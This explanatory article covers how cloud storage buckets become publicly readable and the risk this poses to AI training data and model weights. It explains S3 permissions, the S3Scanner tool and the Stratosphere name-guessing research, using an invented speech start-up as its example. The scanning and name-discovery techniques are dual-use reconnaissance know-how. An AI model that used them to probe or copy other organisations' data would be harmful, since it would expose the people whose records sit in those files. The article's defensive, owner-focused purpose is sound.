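# Publicly readable cloud storage buckets and the exposure of AI training data and model weights

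## How a storage bucket becomes publicly readable

A cloud storage bucket is a named container for files on computers rented out by Amazon, Google, Microsoft or another provider. Its owner decides who may open it. Companies, universities and governments use buckets to store backups, website images, customer records and satellite photographs. Organisations that build artificial intelligence also use them for training data, finished models and user uploads. Some buckets are open to anyone on the internet without a login, often intentionally. But several AI organisations, including Microsoft and Anthropic, have exposed files they meant to keep private. It is not obvious how much of the blame belongs to a bucket's default settings and how much to what people do to it afterwards.

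The best-known service of this kind is Amazon Simple Storage Service (S3), run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). S3 started in 2006 with about one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of capacity. In March 2026, AWS counted more than 500 trillion files stored in S3 across hundreds of exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). Google Cloud Storage and Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage work similarly, though Microsoft calls a bucket a "container" and a file a "blob".

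### Buckets, objects and names

A file in a bucket is called an object. AWS describes an object as having a key (the file's name), a value (its content) and a version number. The content can be any sequence of bytes up to 50 terabytes. Apparent folders are usually just slashes in the key.

To set up a bucket, a customer needs at minimum to choose a name and an access setting, which is private unless the customer changes it, according to *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, a study by Izhikevich, Voelker and colleagues of the people searching for open storage. AWS's *General purpose bucket naming rules* requires a name to have 3 to 63 characters, to use only lowercase letters, digits, hyphens and periods, and to differ from every other bucket name in Amazon's ordinary commercial regions. The owner can't rename the bucket later.

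Names have to be unique because they form part of web addresses. AWS's *Virtual hosting of general purpose buckets* documents the standard pattern, in which an S3 object's address starts with the bucket's name, continues with a region code and Amazon's domain, and ends with the object's key. Google also offers a form with one shared host name followed by the bucket and object names. Microsoft's addresses begin with the name of the customer's storage account. Anybody who knows the names can assemble the address and send a request from a browser, and the provider then checks whether the request has permission.

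Requesting a storage bucket by name can reveal that it exists even if its contents are private. *Stratosphere* (2021), by Cable, Gregory and colleagues, describes a system for finding buckets that sorted names by the HTTP status code returned: 404 meant the bucket did not exist, 403 meant it existed but was private, and 200 meant it was public.

Outsiders can discover a bucket's name even though there is no public register of names and Izhikevich and colleagues put the number of possible ones at roughly 10<sup>101</sup>, far too many to try. People pick names they can remember, and every link to a file in the bucket reveals the name. For that reason, AWS tells customers to leave sensitive information out of bucket names. It also suggests adding a long random string to make them unpredictable. When an owner deletes an ordinary bucket, a stranger can claim the old name and receive requests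 meant for the previous owner. AWS prevents this with a newer kind of name that ends in the customer's account number and region, which nobody else can ever register, but these names do not hide a bucket. AWS's *General purpose buckets overview* advises customers not to depend on naming conventions for "security verification purposes".

### Four permissions

Calling a bucket "public" is imprecise, because a stranger may be able to do some things with it and not others. Four permissions matter most. The table lists their names in S3's access control lists (ACLs), the older of Amazon's two main ways of granting access. An ACL is attached to a bucket or a single object, and each entry specifies who has access and what they may do.

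| Permission | Name in an S3 ACL | What a stranger who holds it can do |
|---|---|---|
| List | READ, on the bucket | See the names of the files |
| Read | READ, on the object | Download the file and its metadata |
| Write | WRITE, on the bucket | Add new files |
| Change permissions | WRITE_ACP, on either | Rewrite the ACL, and so grant further access |

The first two rows are easy to confuse because AWS uses the word READ for both permissions. According to AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview*, READ allows listing when the owner grants it on a bucket and downloading when the owner grants it on an object. Giving the public READ on a bucket therefore exposes the list of its files but not their contents. A file can also be open to everyone in a bucket that nobody can list, but a stranger then needs its exact address to download it. Public listing matters a great deal in practice because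 anyone who knows the bucket's name can get a complete inventory of its files and, if the files are also public, copy them all.

Public write access is a separate danger. According to AWS, an ACL that grants strangers WRITE permission lets them add files but not overwrite or delete files that belong to someone else. The bucket's owner pays to store whatever they add. For an AI team, the added files may be a bigger problem than the bill, because a training script that reads every file in a folder will also read any that a stranger put there. A bucket policy, the newer mechanism, can also let the public replace existing files.

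Permission to change permissions is the least visible of the four and arguably the worst. A stranger who can rewrite a bucket's ACL can award himself listing and writing. If he can rewrite an object's ACL, he can award himself that object. (S3 has a milder companion, READ_ACP, which only lets someone see who has access. It also shows an intruder where the gaps are.)

### One file, three ways to open it

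Suppose Fernwood, an invented start-up working on speech recognition, has a bucket named fernwood-speech. It holds four private objects: voice recordings (clips.zip), their transcripts (labels.csv), a trained model (model-final.bin), and a copy of the customer database (backup.sql). A contractor at another firm needs labels.csv, and a Fernwood engineer sets out to share it.

She could use the file's ACL. On a new bucket she must first enable ACLs, because S3 now disables them by default. According to AWS's *I allowed public access on my bucket's ACL*, an owner can add a public ACL only after turning off the relevant part of Block Public Access. Block Public Access is Amazon's set of four switches that override any permission that would make a bucket public. She then adds an entry giving READ on labels.csv to All Users, Amazon's name for the group containing everyone in the world, with or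 without an account. The transcripts are now publicly readable, and the other three files stay private.

She could easily add the entry to the bucket instead of the file by mistake. The contractor still couldn't download anything, but any stranger could see that a file called backup.sql exists. She could also pick the group called Authenticated Users, which includes everyone with an AWS account, because she reasonably assumes it means Fernwood's own staff. Public write access is harder to grant by accident because, according to AWS, the web console offers only READ and READ_ACP for the public. An owner has to grant WRITE through the command line or a program, so when a bucket's ACL lets anyone upload files, a script is a more likely cause than a mistaken click.

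Her second option is a bucket policy, a written set of rules attached to the bucket as a whole. The working part might look like this:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": "*",
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::fernwood-speech/*"
```

The "Principal" line states who gets access, and an asterisk there, together with "Allow", lets in anyone, "even if they're not signed in to AWS", according to AWS's *How Amazon S3 works with IAM*. The "Action" is reading. The last line states which objects the rule covers, and the asterisk at its end covers all of them. So the contractor can read the transcripts, but so can anyone else, along with the recordings, the model, the customer database and any file Fernwood adds later. Replacing that final asterisk with "labels.csv" would have confined the rule to one file. The broad version suits a public website, where every object should be visible,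 and an engineer in a hurry could easily copy it from a tutorial about websites. The policy doesn't allow listing, which is a separate action, but an outsider could still guess a common file name such as backup.sql and download the file.

The third option is for the engineer to generate a signed link, which leaves the bucket's settings unchanged. The link, which AWS calls a presigned URL, is the ordinary web address of labels.csv with a cryptographic signature and an expiry time added. S3 still refuses requests for the plain address but returns the file to anyone who uses the full link. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* compares such links to bearer tokens, which grant access to whoever holds them. If the contractor forwards the link to a colleague or pastes it into a public forum, anyone who finds it can download the file repeatedly until the link expires. S3 limits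 the lifetime to twelve hours for links created in the web console and seven days for links created with Amazon's programming tools. Azure's equivalent, the SAS token, has different rules.

A signed link grants no more access than its creator has, and it stops working before its expiry time if the owner revokes the credentials used to sign it. An owner can also restrict signed links further with a policy. For example, one of AWS's sample policies rejects any signed request whose signature is more than ten minutes old.

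Each of these routes grants access independently. If Fernwood's engineer tried all of them, deleting the policy would leave the ACL entry in force, and removing the ACL entry would leave the link working until it expired. A person checking the bucket has to look in each place, and won't find a link already sent in any of the bucket's settings.

Google and Microsoft arrange the same choices differently. On Google Cloud, the owner grants the Storage Object Viewer role to "allUsers" for the whole bucket or a folder within it, and can open a single object through an ACL. According to Google Cloud's *Make data public*, "any user with knowledge of the object URI" (its address) can then fetch the file for as long as it stays public. On Microsoft Azure, the storage account, which is the level above the container, must permit anonymous access, and then somebody must open the container itself. Microsoft's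 *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs* describes two access levels. "Blob" lets anonymous users read files whose addresses they know but not list them, while "Container" lets them do both. Azure has no setting that opens one blob and keeps the others in its container closed, so an owner who wants to publish one file through anonymous access must put it in its own container or make the others public too.

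### What AI teams put in buckets

Fernwood's four files are a fair sample of what an AI team stores. Teams keep raw data, such as recordings, photographs or scraped text, and the labels that people have added to it. They also keep model weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone who has that file can usually run and modify the model. During training, they save checkpoints, snapshots from which an interrupted run can resume. A company with a public product also stores its users' uploads and logs of what they typed. Backups can contain any of this data, as well as secrets such as the passwords, access keys and tokens that let one program log in to another.

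Size is one reason training data and model weights end up in object storage. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A training checkpoint commonly needs about twelve more bytes per parameter, for a more precise copy of the weights and the running averages used in training, so it comes close to a terabyte. A team may save dozens of them. S3 originally limited objects to 5 gigabytes, but the limit is now 50 terabytes, so a single object can hold an entire checkpoint.

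Teams also use buckets because they make sharing easy. Training spreads over many machines that all need the same data, and a machine that replaces a failed one has to load the latest checkpoint from somewhere. A bucket serves them all through one address, and it can serve people outside the organisation in the same way. Labelling contractors need to see images in a browser, a partner wants to try a model, and other researchers want the dataset behind a paper. These are legitimate reasons to give outsiders access, but opening the bucket to everyone is often less work than giving each of them an account.

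The risk grows when one bucket serves several of these purposes. A team that makes a bucket public to release a dataset may also expose a backup stored there. For Azure, Microsoft advises customers to move intentionally public containers into separate storage accounts, then block anonymous access to all other accounts. This is sensible with any provider because a careless setting in a private account is then less likely to expose data.

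### Public on purpose, and public by accident

Many buckets are meant to be public. Google maintains one with images from the Landsat earth-observation satellites, and Google Cloud's *Access public data* uses it to show how to download files without an account. Common Crawl, a web archive used to train many language models, distributes its files free of charge from Amazon's storage. Websites keep their pictures in public buckets. Azure has a container for website files, named $web, that stays public even when the owner forbids anonymous access to the rest of the account.

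A count of public buckets is therefore not a count of mistakes. To try to tell mistakes from deliberate publication, Cable and colleagues ran the file names in the public buckets they found through a tool that recognises 60 patterns typical of sensitive material, such as private keys and database dumps. They got matches in 10.6% of the buckets. The figure depends entirely on names because, for ethical reasons, they did not open the files. A file named like a private key could be a harmless dummy, and a scanned passport called IMG_0042.jpg could be missed. The absence of a match also does not show that the owner meant to publish. Still, the figure suggests that most public buckets hold nothing obviously secret, but that a substantial minority might.

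In a second test, the same researchers classed a bucket as misconfigured, regardless of its contents, if its ACL let the public write to it, delete from it or change the ACL itself. This is a firmer sign of error, because probably few owners would want to allow any of these.

Both tests are meant to identify exposure, which is access that the owner did not intend. Exposure begins when a stranger could get in, whether or not anybody does. The definition depends on the owner's intention, which an outsider usually can't observe. It can also be awkward to apply, as when Fernwood's engineer wrote a policy to open one file and opened four. That single rule made the transcripts public, as she intended, but also exposed the customer database.

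The cause of an exposure matters as much as the contents of the bucket, because different causes call for different remedies. Sometimes access was public from the start. Large providers now make new buckets private by default, but a program built on top of a bucket can have its own default, and may give every file it handles a public address unless the user opts out. In that case, nobody at the company decides to publish, and the person uploading a draft may not know there was a choice. A safer default would have prevented the exposure without that person having to do anything.

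In other cases, the bucket started out private and someone opened it to share a file, get a website working, or get rid of an error message before a deadline. A private default helps less here because the owner has overridden it, although the extra steps and warnings may stop some people. Others will click through them and forget to close the bucket, so the owner needs a way to notice later that it is still open.

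Files in a private bucket can also be exposed if a signed link or an access key leaks, for example in published code or the source of a web page. Strictly speaking, the bucket is not publicly readable, since a stranger needs the link or key to get in. But anyone who finds it gets whatever access it carries, which for a key can include reading and writing to every bucket in the account. The owner can't detect or stop the leak through the bucket's public-access settings, which are already closed. The leak continues until the link expires or the owner revokes the key.

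## S3Scanner: checking a list of names for open buckets

A bucket's owner can learn a good deal about its exposure by sending the provider the same requests a stranger would. S3Scanner, a free command-line program, does this for a list of bucket names. Dan Salmon, who goes by sa7mon on the code-hosting site GitHub, first wrote it in Python, and the current version is in Go. Its GitHub repository dates from June 2017, according to the catalogue entry *sa7mon/S3Scanner* on Ecosyste.ms. Terminal Trove's *s3scanner* lists about 3,200 GitHub users who have starred it. Kali Linux and other operating systems for security testers offer it as a package, so attackers can get it as easily as defenders.

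S3Scanner checks bucket names that the user supplies and does not generate new ones, so the number of real buckets in its results depends on the list. Cable and colleagues' paper on Stratosphere lists it among open-source scanners that generate candidate names from a word list and template patterns, but the program's documentation contradicts this. Salmon's GitHub instructions for *S3Scanner* in April 2021, six months before the conference where the paper appeared, already called for one bucket name or a file of names. The current version works the same way. According to *Confirm exposed S3 buckets from a name list*, a guide from Trickest, a company that hosts security tools, S3Scanner "does not invent names." People often run it on the output of a name generator, which may explain the mistake.

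### How a check works

The current instructions for *S3Scanner*, by sa7mon, require exactly one source of names: a single name, a text file with one name per line, or a message queue. If a name appears twice in the file, the program checks it once. It also skips names that break the bucket naming rules, according to Context7's *S3Scanner*, a machine-written summary of the code. The program checks four buckets at a time unless the user chooses another number.

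For each name, the program first checks whether the bucket exists. S3-style services have a lightweight request for this, HEAD Bucket, which returns no file names. Tencent Cloud, a Chinese provider with such a service, documents the same replies that Stratosphere relied on: 200 for open, 403 for closed and 404 for no such bucket.

These codes don't always identify the cause of an error. Red Hat's *Appendix C. S3 common response status codes* lists a suspended user account and a wrongly set clock among the causes of a 403. AWS sample code treats "not found" as a sign that the name is available, but for any other error it prints a message that either the caller has no access or something else went wrong. A 404 is therefore fairly firm evidence that no bucket has that name, while a 403 shows only that the particular request failed.

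Even a bucket that returns a genuine 403 when someone tries to list its files may still allow more dangerous actions. Cable and colleagues found that 5% of private AWS buckets with publicly readable permissions also let anyone change those permissions, and so open the bucket.

S3Scanner checks five permissions: READ, WRITE, READ_ACP, WRITE_ACP and FULL_CONTROL, which combines the other four. On AWS, it checks these permissions for both All Users and Authenticated Users. With other providers, it checks only anonymous access. It ignores permissions granted to a named person or company, so it can't show whether a former contractor still has access.

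The instructions misleadingly describe READ as permission to "List and view all files". On an S3 bucket, it allows only listing. *S3 Clones in the Neoclouds*, cloud security company Wiz's survey of services that imitate S3, describes the same limit at DigitalOcean, where a stranger can list the files in a public bucket but can open only those individually made public.

A scanner can harmlessly test whether the public can list a bucket's files by trying to list them. Testing write access directly would mean uploading a file to a bucket that may belong to someone else, and S3Scanner's command line has no option for this. Instead, the program looks for a write entry in the bucket's access control list (ACL), if the bucket allows it to read the ACL. This check can't detect a bucket policy that lets the public write. It is also less useful on new buckets, where ACLs are disabled by default. AWS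 still answers requests to read the ACL when ACLs are disabled, but only a policy can then give the public write access.

When S3Scanner can't read a bucket's ACL, it may be unable to determine whether the bucket is publicly writable. pkg.go.dev's *bucket* (2025), which documents a modified copy of the code, shows how the program records this. Each permission has one field for anonymous users and another for logged-in users, and each field holds 0 for denied, 1 for allowed or 2 for unknown. The ordinary printed output lists only the permissions that the scanner found, so empty brackets can mean either "denied" or "unknown". Users can tell the two apart with the JSON output, a structured text format that includes the numbers.

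Software errors can also leave gaps. In the bug report *Error during anon ReadACL*, Sebbito describes calling S3Scanner's code from another program without AWS credentials. The ACL request failed on some buckets because the software still tried to find credentials. Such a failure doesn't show that the bucket is closed.

### Listing files and handling long lists

By default, S3Scanner checks a bucket's permissions and moves on to the next name. If the user asks for a listing, it also collects the names and sizes of the files in buckets that allow listing. It requests them in pages of 1,000 and stops after 5,000 pages, so it covers at most five million files per bucket. A training set that stores each image or audio clip as a separate file can have more files than that, and S3Scanner will then report a file count and total size that are too low.

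The current version has no option to download the files. The Python version had a "dump" mode that copied the contents of open buckets to the user's computer, which carried some risk for the person scanning. Before version 2.0.2, an attacker could exploit a flaw by setting up a bucket with "../" in a file name, according to releasealert.dev's *sa7mon/S3Scanner*. Those characters mean "go up one folder", so the name could lead the program outside the folder it was supposed to use.

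S3Scanner can save its results in a PostgreSQL database, with the date of each scan. A security team could then search for every bucket that lets the public list its files, without running the scan again. The team also needs to protect the database, because it lists the buckets the organisation has left open.

For very long lists, several machines can share the work through RabbitMQ, a program that holds messages in a queue until another program collects them. One program adds bucket names to the queue, and copies of S3Scanner on different machines take the names out and check the buckets. A company could also use the queue for routine monitoring by adding a bucket's name whenever someone creates or changes that bucket.

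Besides AWS, the program has built-in support for Google Cloud, DigitalOcean, DreamHost, Linode and Scaleway, but not Azure. Users can add other S3-compatible services through a settings file, which may be useful to AI teams that rent computing power from smaller providers such as Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda Labs. But these services don't always behave like S3. When Wiz's researcher tried a command for deleting a bucket's policy on one of them, the command deleted the bucket itself.

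### Five names at Fernwood

Suppose Fernwood, the invented speech-recognition start-up, puts five of its own bucket names in a file and runs S3Scanner with listing turned on. For the check on logged-in users, it borrows credentials from an AWS account that has nothing to do with the company. Its own credentials would let it into its own buckets and could make them look open to every AWS customer. The results might look like this:

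```
exists    | fernwood-site    | us-east-1 | AuthUsers: []     | AllUsers: [READ] | 212 objects (1.4 GB)
exists    | fernwood-clips   | us-east-1 | AuthUsers: [READ] | AllUsers: []
exists    | fernwood-uploads | eu-west-1 | AuthUsers: []     | AllUsers: [READ, WRITE, READ_ACP] | 48310 objects (96.2 GB)
not_exist | fernwood-demo
exists    | fernwood-speech  | us-east-1 | AuthUsers: []     | AllUsers: []
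```

The bucket fernwood-site holds pictures for the company's website, so anyone should be able to open them. Visitors don't need to list the bucket's contents, though, because each web page already contains the addresses of its pictures. Public listing lets anyone look through all 212 file names for something that doesn't belong there, such as a picture of an unannounced product. Fernwood should check the names itself and then turn public listing off.

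Fernwood keeps recordings for its labelling contractors in the bucket fernwood-clips. Anonymous visitors can't list them, but any logged-in AWS user can. Anyone can open an AWS account, so the list is public in practice.

The urgent case is fernwood-uploads, where the product stores customers' recordings. Anyone can see the names of 48,310 files and upload new files. WRITE appears in the results because the public can also read the bucket's ACL, where the scanner found a write entry. The line doesn't show whether strangers can download the recordings, but Fernwood can test that by opening the plain address of one of its own files in a logged-out browser. Turning on Block Public Access would close the bucket to strangers, but would break the product if customers' uploads depend on public access. Fernwood should also look for files it doesn't recognise before it trains a model on anything in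 the bucket.

There is no bucket called fernwood-demo, which is fine if Fernwood never made one. But if Fernwood deleted the bucket, a stranger could claim the name, so Fernwood should find and remove any links or scripts that still point there.

The result for fernwood-speech looks the most reassuring but is the most seriously wrong. The engineer's policy opened this bucket to reading but not to listing. The scanner's attempt to list the files fails and the ACL is private, so the brackets come back empty, as they would if she had never written the policy, even though the customer database is still exposed.

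### Missed exposures and false alarms

S3Scanner can't find readable files in an unlistable bucket because it has only the bucket's name. An outsider can guess likely file names, but this works poorly. AWS re:Post's *Why Does S3 Return 403 Instead of 404* explains that someone without permission to list a bucket gets a 403 even for a file that doesn't exist, so a wrong guess looks the same as a private file. Fernwood's own staff know the file names and can check each file by requesting it without logging in.

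This problem is worse with some of the services that imitate S3. Wiz found that most of the imitators that allow public buckets don't let strangers list the files in them. At Nebius, Wiz's researcher could retrieve a file anonymously only by knowing its name, even though the company's sample policy was supposed to permit listing. A scan that depends on listing could report such a bucket as closed even though every file in it was available. Cloudflare also puts a random string, different for each customer, in the addresses of its public buckets, so the bucket's name alone isn't enough to find the files.

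S3Scanner also misses signed links, because they do not change the bucket's settings. Wiz points out that anything that logs web addresses, such as a browser extension, may record these links.

Content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's files on servers near its visitors, can hide public files too. An owner can let the network read a private bucket and pass its files on to the public. Anyone who tries to read the bucket directly, including S3Scanner, gets a 403, but the same files are open to everyone at the network's address. This arrangement is sensible for a website's pictures, but it also exposes any backup left among them.

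The scanner can also raise false alarms. The most common cause is probably data that the owner meant to publish, such as Google's Landsat images, because S3Scanner can detect that a bucket is open but not whether the owner intended it to be. Less obviously, ACL entries that have no effect can also cause false alarms. If Fernwood ran the scan with its own credentials, it could read the ACL of a bucket that Block Public Access protects and find an old entry granting WRITE to everyone, even though AWS would be ignoring that entry. Prowler's *S3 bucket ACL does not grant write access to Everyone* describes a check that owners can run on their own accounts, and the check takes Block Public Access into account for this reason.

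Wiz found that the default ACL on Lambda Labs buckets contains the entry that would make them public on Amazon, yet the researcher couldn't open a bucket without credentials. Someone who checked only the ACL would have wrongly concluded that the bucket was public.

An owner should also check that the buckets in the results are its own. A bucket called fernwood-backup, for example, might belong to an unrelated business. The owner can compare the results with the list of buckets in its account, and can also run a tool such as YES3 Scanner, which reads the settings from inside the account.

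### Checking other people's buckets

S3Scanner doesn't require the user to own the buckets on the list. A court might treat a program that requests thousands of public addresses in search of mistakes differently from a browser that requests one. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of research on how organisations deal with security flaws, reports that people who run large scans of other organisations' servers face this uncertainty. They fear that others will treat even a well-meant scan as unauthorised access, or sue them for damage, and they also worry about overloading the servers. Asking every owner for consent first isn't feasible at that scale, and it is even harder with buckets because their names often don't reveal who owns them.

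Cable and colleagues looked only at file names and other metadata, except that they opened the index pages of public websites hosted by Alibaba. When file names suggested that a bucket exposed sensitive data, they tried to notify its owner or the cloud provider. Three parties contacted them about the scans, and none asked them to stop.

This restraint only partly protects the people whose records are in the files, because a file name can itself contain a patient's name or a customer's account number. It also doesn't remove the legal doubt, because a strict reading of the law might count listing a stranger's bucket as access, whatever the researcher does next.

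People can learn how S3Scanner works by testing it on their own bucket. For a demonstration in *Scanning s3 buckets* (2023), Santander Pelaez of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online threats, created a public bucket with an easily guessed name. He put only that name in a file and ran S3Scanner without AWS credentials. He then looked at the bucket's files with Amazon's own command-line program and found that the AWS console was already showing a prominent warning about public access. Because permission changes are easy to overlook, he recommended an automated check that alerts the owner to them.

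## Stratosphere: guessing the names of buckets

S3Scanner checks names that somebody else has collected. Cable and colleagues found more than a million real buckets, some from leaked names and others by guessing with Stratosphere, a system that learns how people name buckets. They did so even though about 10<sup>101</sup> names are possible, which they put at 10<sup>62</sup> times the number of IPv6 internet addresses.

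### Names that leak

The richest source of bucket names is the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns a name such as fernwood-site.s3.amazonaws.com into the numeric address of a server. To fetch a file, a computer has to send this full name, which begins with the bucket's name, to a DNS server, usually unencrypted. Some security companies record these lookups and let customers search them. These records are called passive DNS because the operator only records lookups that other people make. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, a 2018 study of open S3 buckets by Continella, Polino and colleagues, reports that VirusTotal, for example, stores the lookups that occur while it visits web addresses and runs suspicious programs sent in by users.

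Cable and colleagues took 2.2 million candidate names from three passive DNS services. Of the names from Farsight, 61% belonged to real buckets, compared with 10% from VirusTotal and 2% from Zetalytics. Passive DNS misses buckets that nobody visits, because they cause no lookups. It also misses a bucket's name when the address puts it after a shared host name, because DNS looks up only the host name. Cable and colleagues expected the method to become less effective as more DNS traffic is encrypted.

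Bucket names also appear in public text. The researchers found about 17,000 real buckets by searching Bing for storage addresses and about 4,400 by searching GitHub for code containing them. Continella and colleagues loaded the home pages of the million most visited websites and found 2,196 buckets supplying their pictures and scripts. Web addresses also accumulate on paste sites and in the databases of services that scan links for security problems. A leaked address can reveal much more than a bucket's name. *The Silent Spill* (Abdou, 2026) found 12,331 potential exposures in such public collections, including 26 working password-reset links.

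People who don't want to collect bucket names can use GrayhatWarfare, a search engine for open buckets that lets them search by file name. SOCRadar's *Over 400K Buckets and 10.4B Files Are Public Due to Cloud Misconfigurations* (2023) describes GrayhatWarfare's basic searches as free and most other features as paid. Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, says GrayhatWarfare finds buckets by generating likely names and testing them, but Cable and colleagues found little public information about its methods. Bucket owners can also search the index for their own company's name.

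### The earlier scanner

Continella and colleagues also guessed bucket names. Their program tried combinations of three and four characters, English words, and pairs of words. It varied them by dropping or doubling letters and by adding endings such as ".com". From 8.6 million guesses it found 132,686 real buckets, a hit rate of 1.5%.

Single words, some of them altered, accounted for 93% of those finds. The paper's breakdown implies that about 4.4% of the single-word guesses succeeded, compared with 0.07% of the two-word guesses. People combine words in bucket names, but a program that joins two words at random will rarely pick a pair that someone has used.

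Cable and colleagues rebuilt this scanner to compare it with their own. The 2018 paper didn't give all the scanner's settings, so they chose some themselves, and their version began with random strings of three or four characters. More than 99% of the real names it found were that short, compared with under 4% of the names the original scan found by guessing. Short names are easy to find because letters and digits allow only about 1.7 million of them, and many are taken. But 98% of the real names from leaked sources were longer than four characters, and the median length was 13.

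A scanner that finds only simple names will also underestimate how often public buckets are vulnerable. Cable and colleagues used zxcvbn, a password-strength estimator, to measure how hard each name was to guess. Vulnerable public buckets, those with sensitive-looking file names or dangerous permissions, were twice as likely as other public buckets to have a hard-to-guess name. Some owners may have relied on the name to keep strangers out, though the measurements can't confirm that.

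### How people name buckets

People make up bucket names much as they make up passwords, often from familiar words. To look for habits in these names, Cable and colleagues used zxcvbn to split them into tokens and compare the tokens with lists of ordinary words, human names, website names, technical terms and file extensions. Any token that matched nothing counted as random, even if it was an abbreviation or a company's name.

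Five patterns covered 60% of all the names:

| Pattern | Share of names | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 28.5% | x7kq92mdv4 |
| Random, known | 12.0% | qvxstatic |
| Random, known, random | 9.8% | zk4upload7q |
| Known, random | 6.5% | test9fk2 |
| Known, random, known | 3.3% | stagingk83xbackup |

Sixty patterns covered 90% of the names, and the thousand most common known tokens appeared in 35% of them. Of the tokens that occurred more than once, 43% always appeared in the same position in the pattern.

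Cloud providers encourage some of this regularity. AWS's *FAQ* on data lakes, which are large stores of raw and processed data, recommends names such as examplecompany-raw-useast1-12345-dev. A company with hundreds of buckets needs a naming system, but an outsider who sees that name could reasonably guess that the company has matching buckets with "stage" or "analytics" in place of "raw".

### How Stratosphere makes a guess

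Stratosphere works in a loop. It first extracts leaked bucket names from passive DNS, Bing and GitHub. It then checks whether each bucket exists on Amazon, Google or Alibaba, using the status codes described earlier. Finally, it trains a generator on the confirmed names and produces a batch of new guesses, which it checks the same way. The names of any real buckets it finds can be added to the training data for the next round.

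Cable and colleagues tested five generators, all based on methods for guessing passwords. The simplest uses five-character sequences to learn which characters tend to follow one another. The second does the same with pairs of tokens. The third learns templates such as "four letters, four digits, hyphen, four letters" and fills them with strings from its training data. The fourth is an LSTM, a type of neural network, which generates a name one character at a time based on all the preceding characters.

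The fifth and most successful is a token grammar, or more formally a probabilistic context-free grammar over tokens. It also uses templates, but each slot holds a kind of token, such as a dictionary word, a number or a file extension. Fernwood, the invented start-up, can show how it works. Its website loads pictures from the bucket fernwood-site, so that name has probably reached passive DNS. Stratosphere splits the name at the hyphen. "Site" is a dictionary word, and "fernwood", let us assume, matches nothing. The program therefore records the template

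```
<other>-<dictionary word>
```

and adds one to its count for that template. It also adds one to the count for "fernwood" among the "other" tokens and for "site" among the dictionary words.

The program guesses a name by picking a template at random, favouring common ones, and filling each slot the same way. It can produce fernwood-speech, the name of the bucket with the customer database, without having seen it before, because other organisations have used "speech" in their bucket names.

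The chance of any particular guess is the chance of its template multiplied by the chance of each token in its slot. Suppose that 1 in 20 training names has this template, that "fernwood" makes up 1 in 100,000 of the "other" tokens, and that "speech" makes up 1 in 500 of the dictionary words. Then

1/20 × 1/100,000 × 1/500 = 1/1,000,000,000.

A one-in-a-billion chance is small, but it is far higher than the chance of about one in 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> that a random string of the same length would match. A scan of the whole cloud would still probably miss fernwood-speech, but someone looking for Fernwood's buckets could keep the template and the first token fixed, and would then need about 500 guesses on average. A single public bucket can therefore make a company's other buckets much easier to find.

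### What a million guesses find

Over about six weeks, the token grammar made 14.7 million guesses and found 286,610 real buckets. Of these, 13,334 were public and 300 contained sensitive-looking file names. The table converts the paper's counts for all five generators to rates per million guesses.

| Generator | Guesses (millions) | Real buckets per million | Public per million | With sensitive file names per million |
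|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token grammar | 14.7 | 19,500 | 907 | 20 |
| Neural network | 16.3 | 15,900 | 858 | 13 |
| Character templates | 16.9 | 11,000 | 574 | 6 |
| Token pairs | 10.3 | 6,400 | 293 | 6 |
| Five-character sequences | 40.4 | 5,300 | 456 | 3 |

Even the best generator made about 50,000 guesses for each bucket it found with a suspicious file name. Automated requests take little effort, so having to make that many guesses wouldn't deter a determined searcher. The buckets that are easiest to guess turn up early, though. The generator that used token pairs had a hit rate of 11% in its first round, but within 150 rounds all five generators had settled between 0.5% and 2.5%.

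Cable and colleagues report that the token grammar found 1.4 times as many buckets with sensitive file names as the rebuilt 2018 scanner, and 2.4 times as many with dangerous permissions. The first advantage looks doubtful because, according to the paper's table of sources, the older scanner ran for one month instead of six weeks and made fewer than half as many guesses. It found about 30 sensitive buckets per million guesses. But Stratosphere didn't count buckets that the leaked sources had already revealed, and the older scanner runs out of short names. After three million guesses, every generator except token pairs had a hit rate 1.5 to 4 times as high as the older scanner's. Stratosphere is therefore most useful in long searches, after the simple names have been used up.

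The paper estimates that a program given a dictionary but no naming patterns would need 353 years on one processor core to guess the easier half of the names from leaked sources. If it were also given each name's pattern, it would need four minutes.

Neither figure includes the time it takes to contact a cloud provider, which slows guessing greatly. The estimate assumes about four million guesses a second, whereas the token grammar's real run averaged about four a second. It also assumes that the guesser already knows the right pattern. The four-minute estimate is good evidence that typical names provide little secrecy, but nobody could search half the cloud in that time.

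Stratosphere also fails to guess names with long random parts. When Cable and colleagues masked those parts and compared only the rest, the token grammar had found at least one real bucket for 93% of the common patterns. It had mostly learned the format of bucket names but couldn't guess the random characters that distinguish them.

### What the open buckets held in 2021

For their security analysis, Cable and colleagues combined the guessed buckets with those from the other sources. They report a total of 2.1 million, which seems to count a bucket once for each source that found it. Their subtotals of distinct buckets add up to about 1.3 million. Of these, about 173,000 let anyone list the files in them.

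The file names included 683,000 database dumps, 99,400 backups and 14,400 private keys. One travel agency's bucket listed more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports. A defence contractor had made only its file names public, but the names alone revealed a good deal about its work.

The paper reports that 10.6% of public buckets have sensitive file names, which may be too high. Its counts for each source add up to fewer than 10,000 such buckets, which is under 6% of 173,000.

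The researchers could see write permissions only for public buckets whose ACL was also publicly readable. Strangers could add or delete files in 13% of these buckets at Amazon, 6% at Google and 57% at Alibaba. Buckets with a readable ACL made up less than a quarter of the public buckets at Amazon and Google, and there were only 123 of them at Alibaba. The percentages probably overstate the problem for public buckets in general, because an owner who leaves the ACL open may well be careless about other permissions too. In 2018, Continella and colleagues tested write access directly by trying to upload a harmless warning file, and could write to 2.7% of all the buckets they found, public and private.

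Amazon's buckets seemed to be getting less secure. Those created or updated within the past year were 1.6 times as likely to be vulnerable as those from five years earlier, and four times as likely as those from ten years earlier. Google's buckets showed no such trend. Vulnerability at Amazon dipped in 2017 and 2018, when the company launched a service for detecting exposed data and published several articles on S3 security, but it soon rose again.

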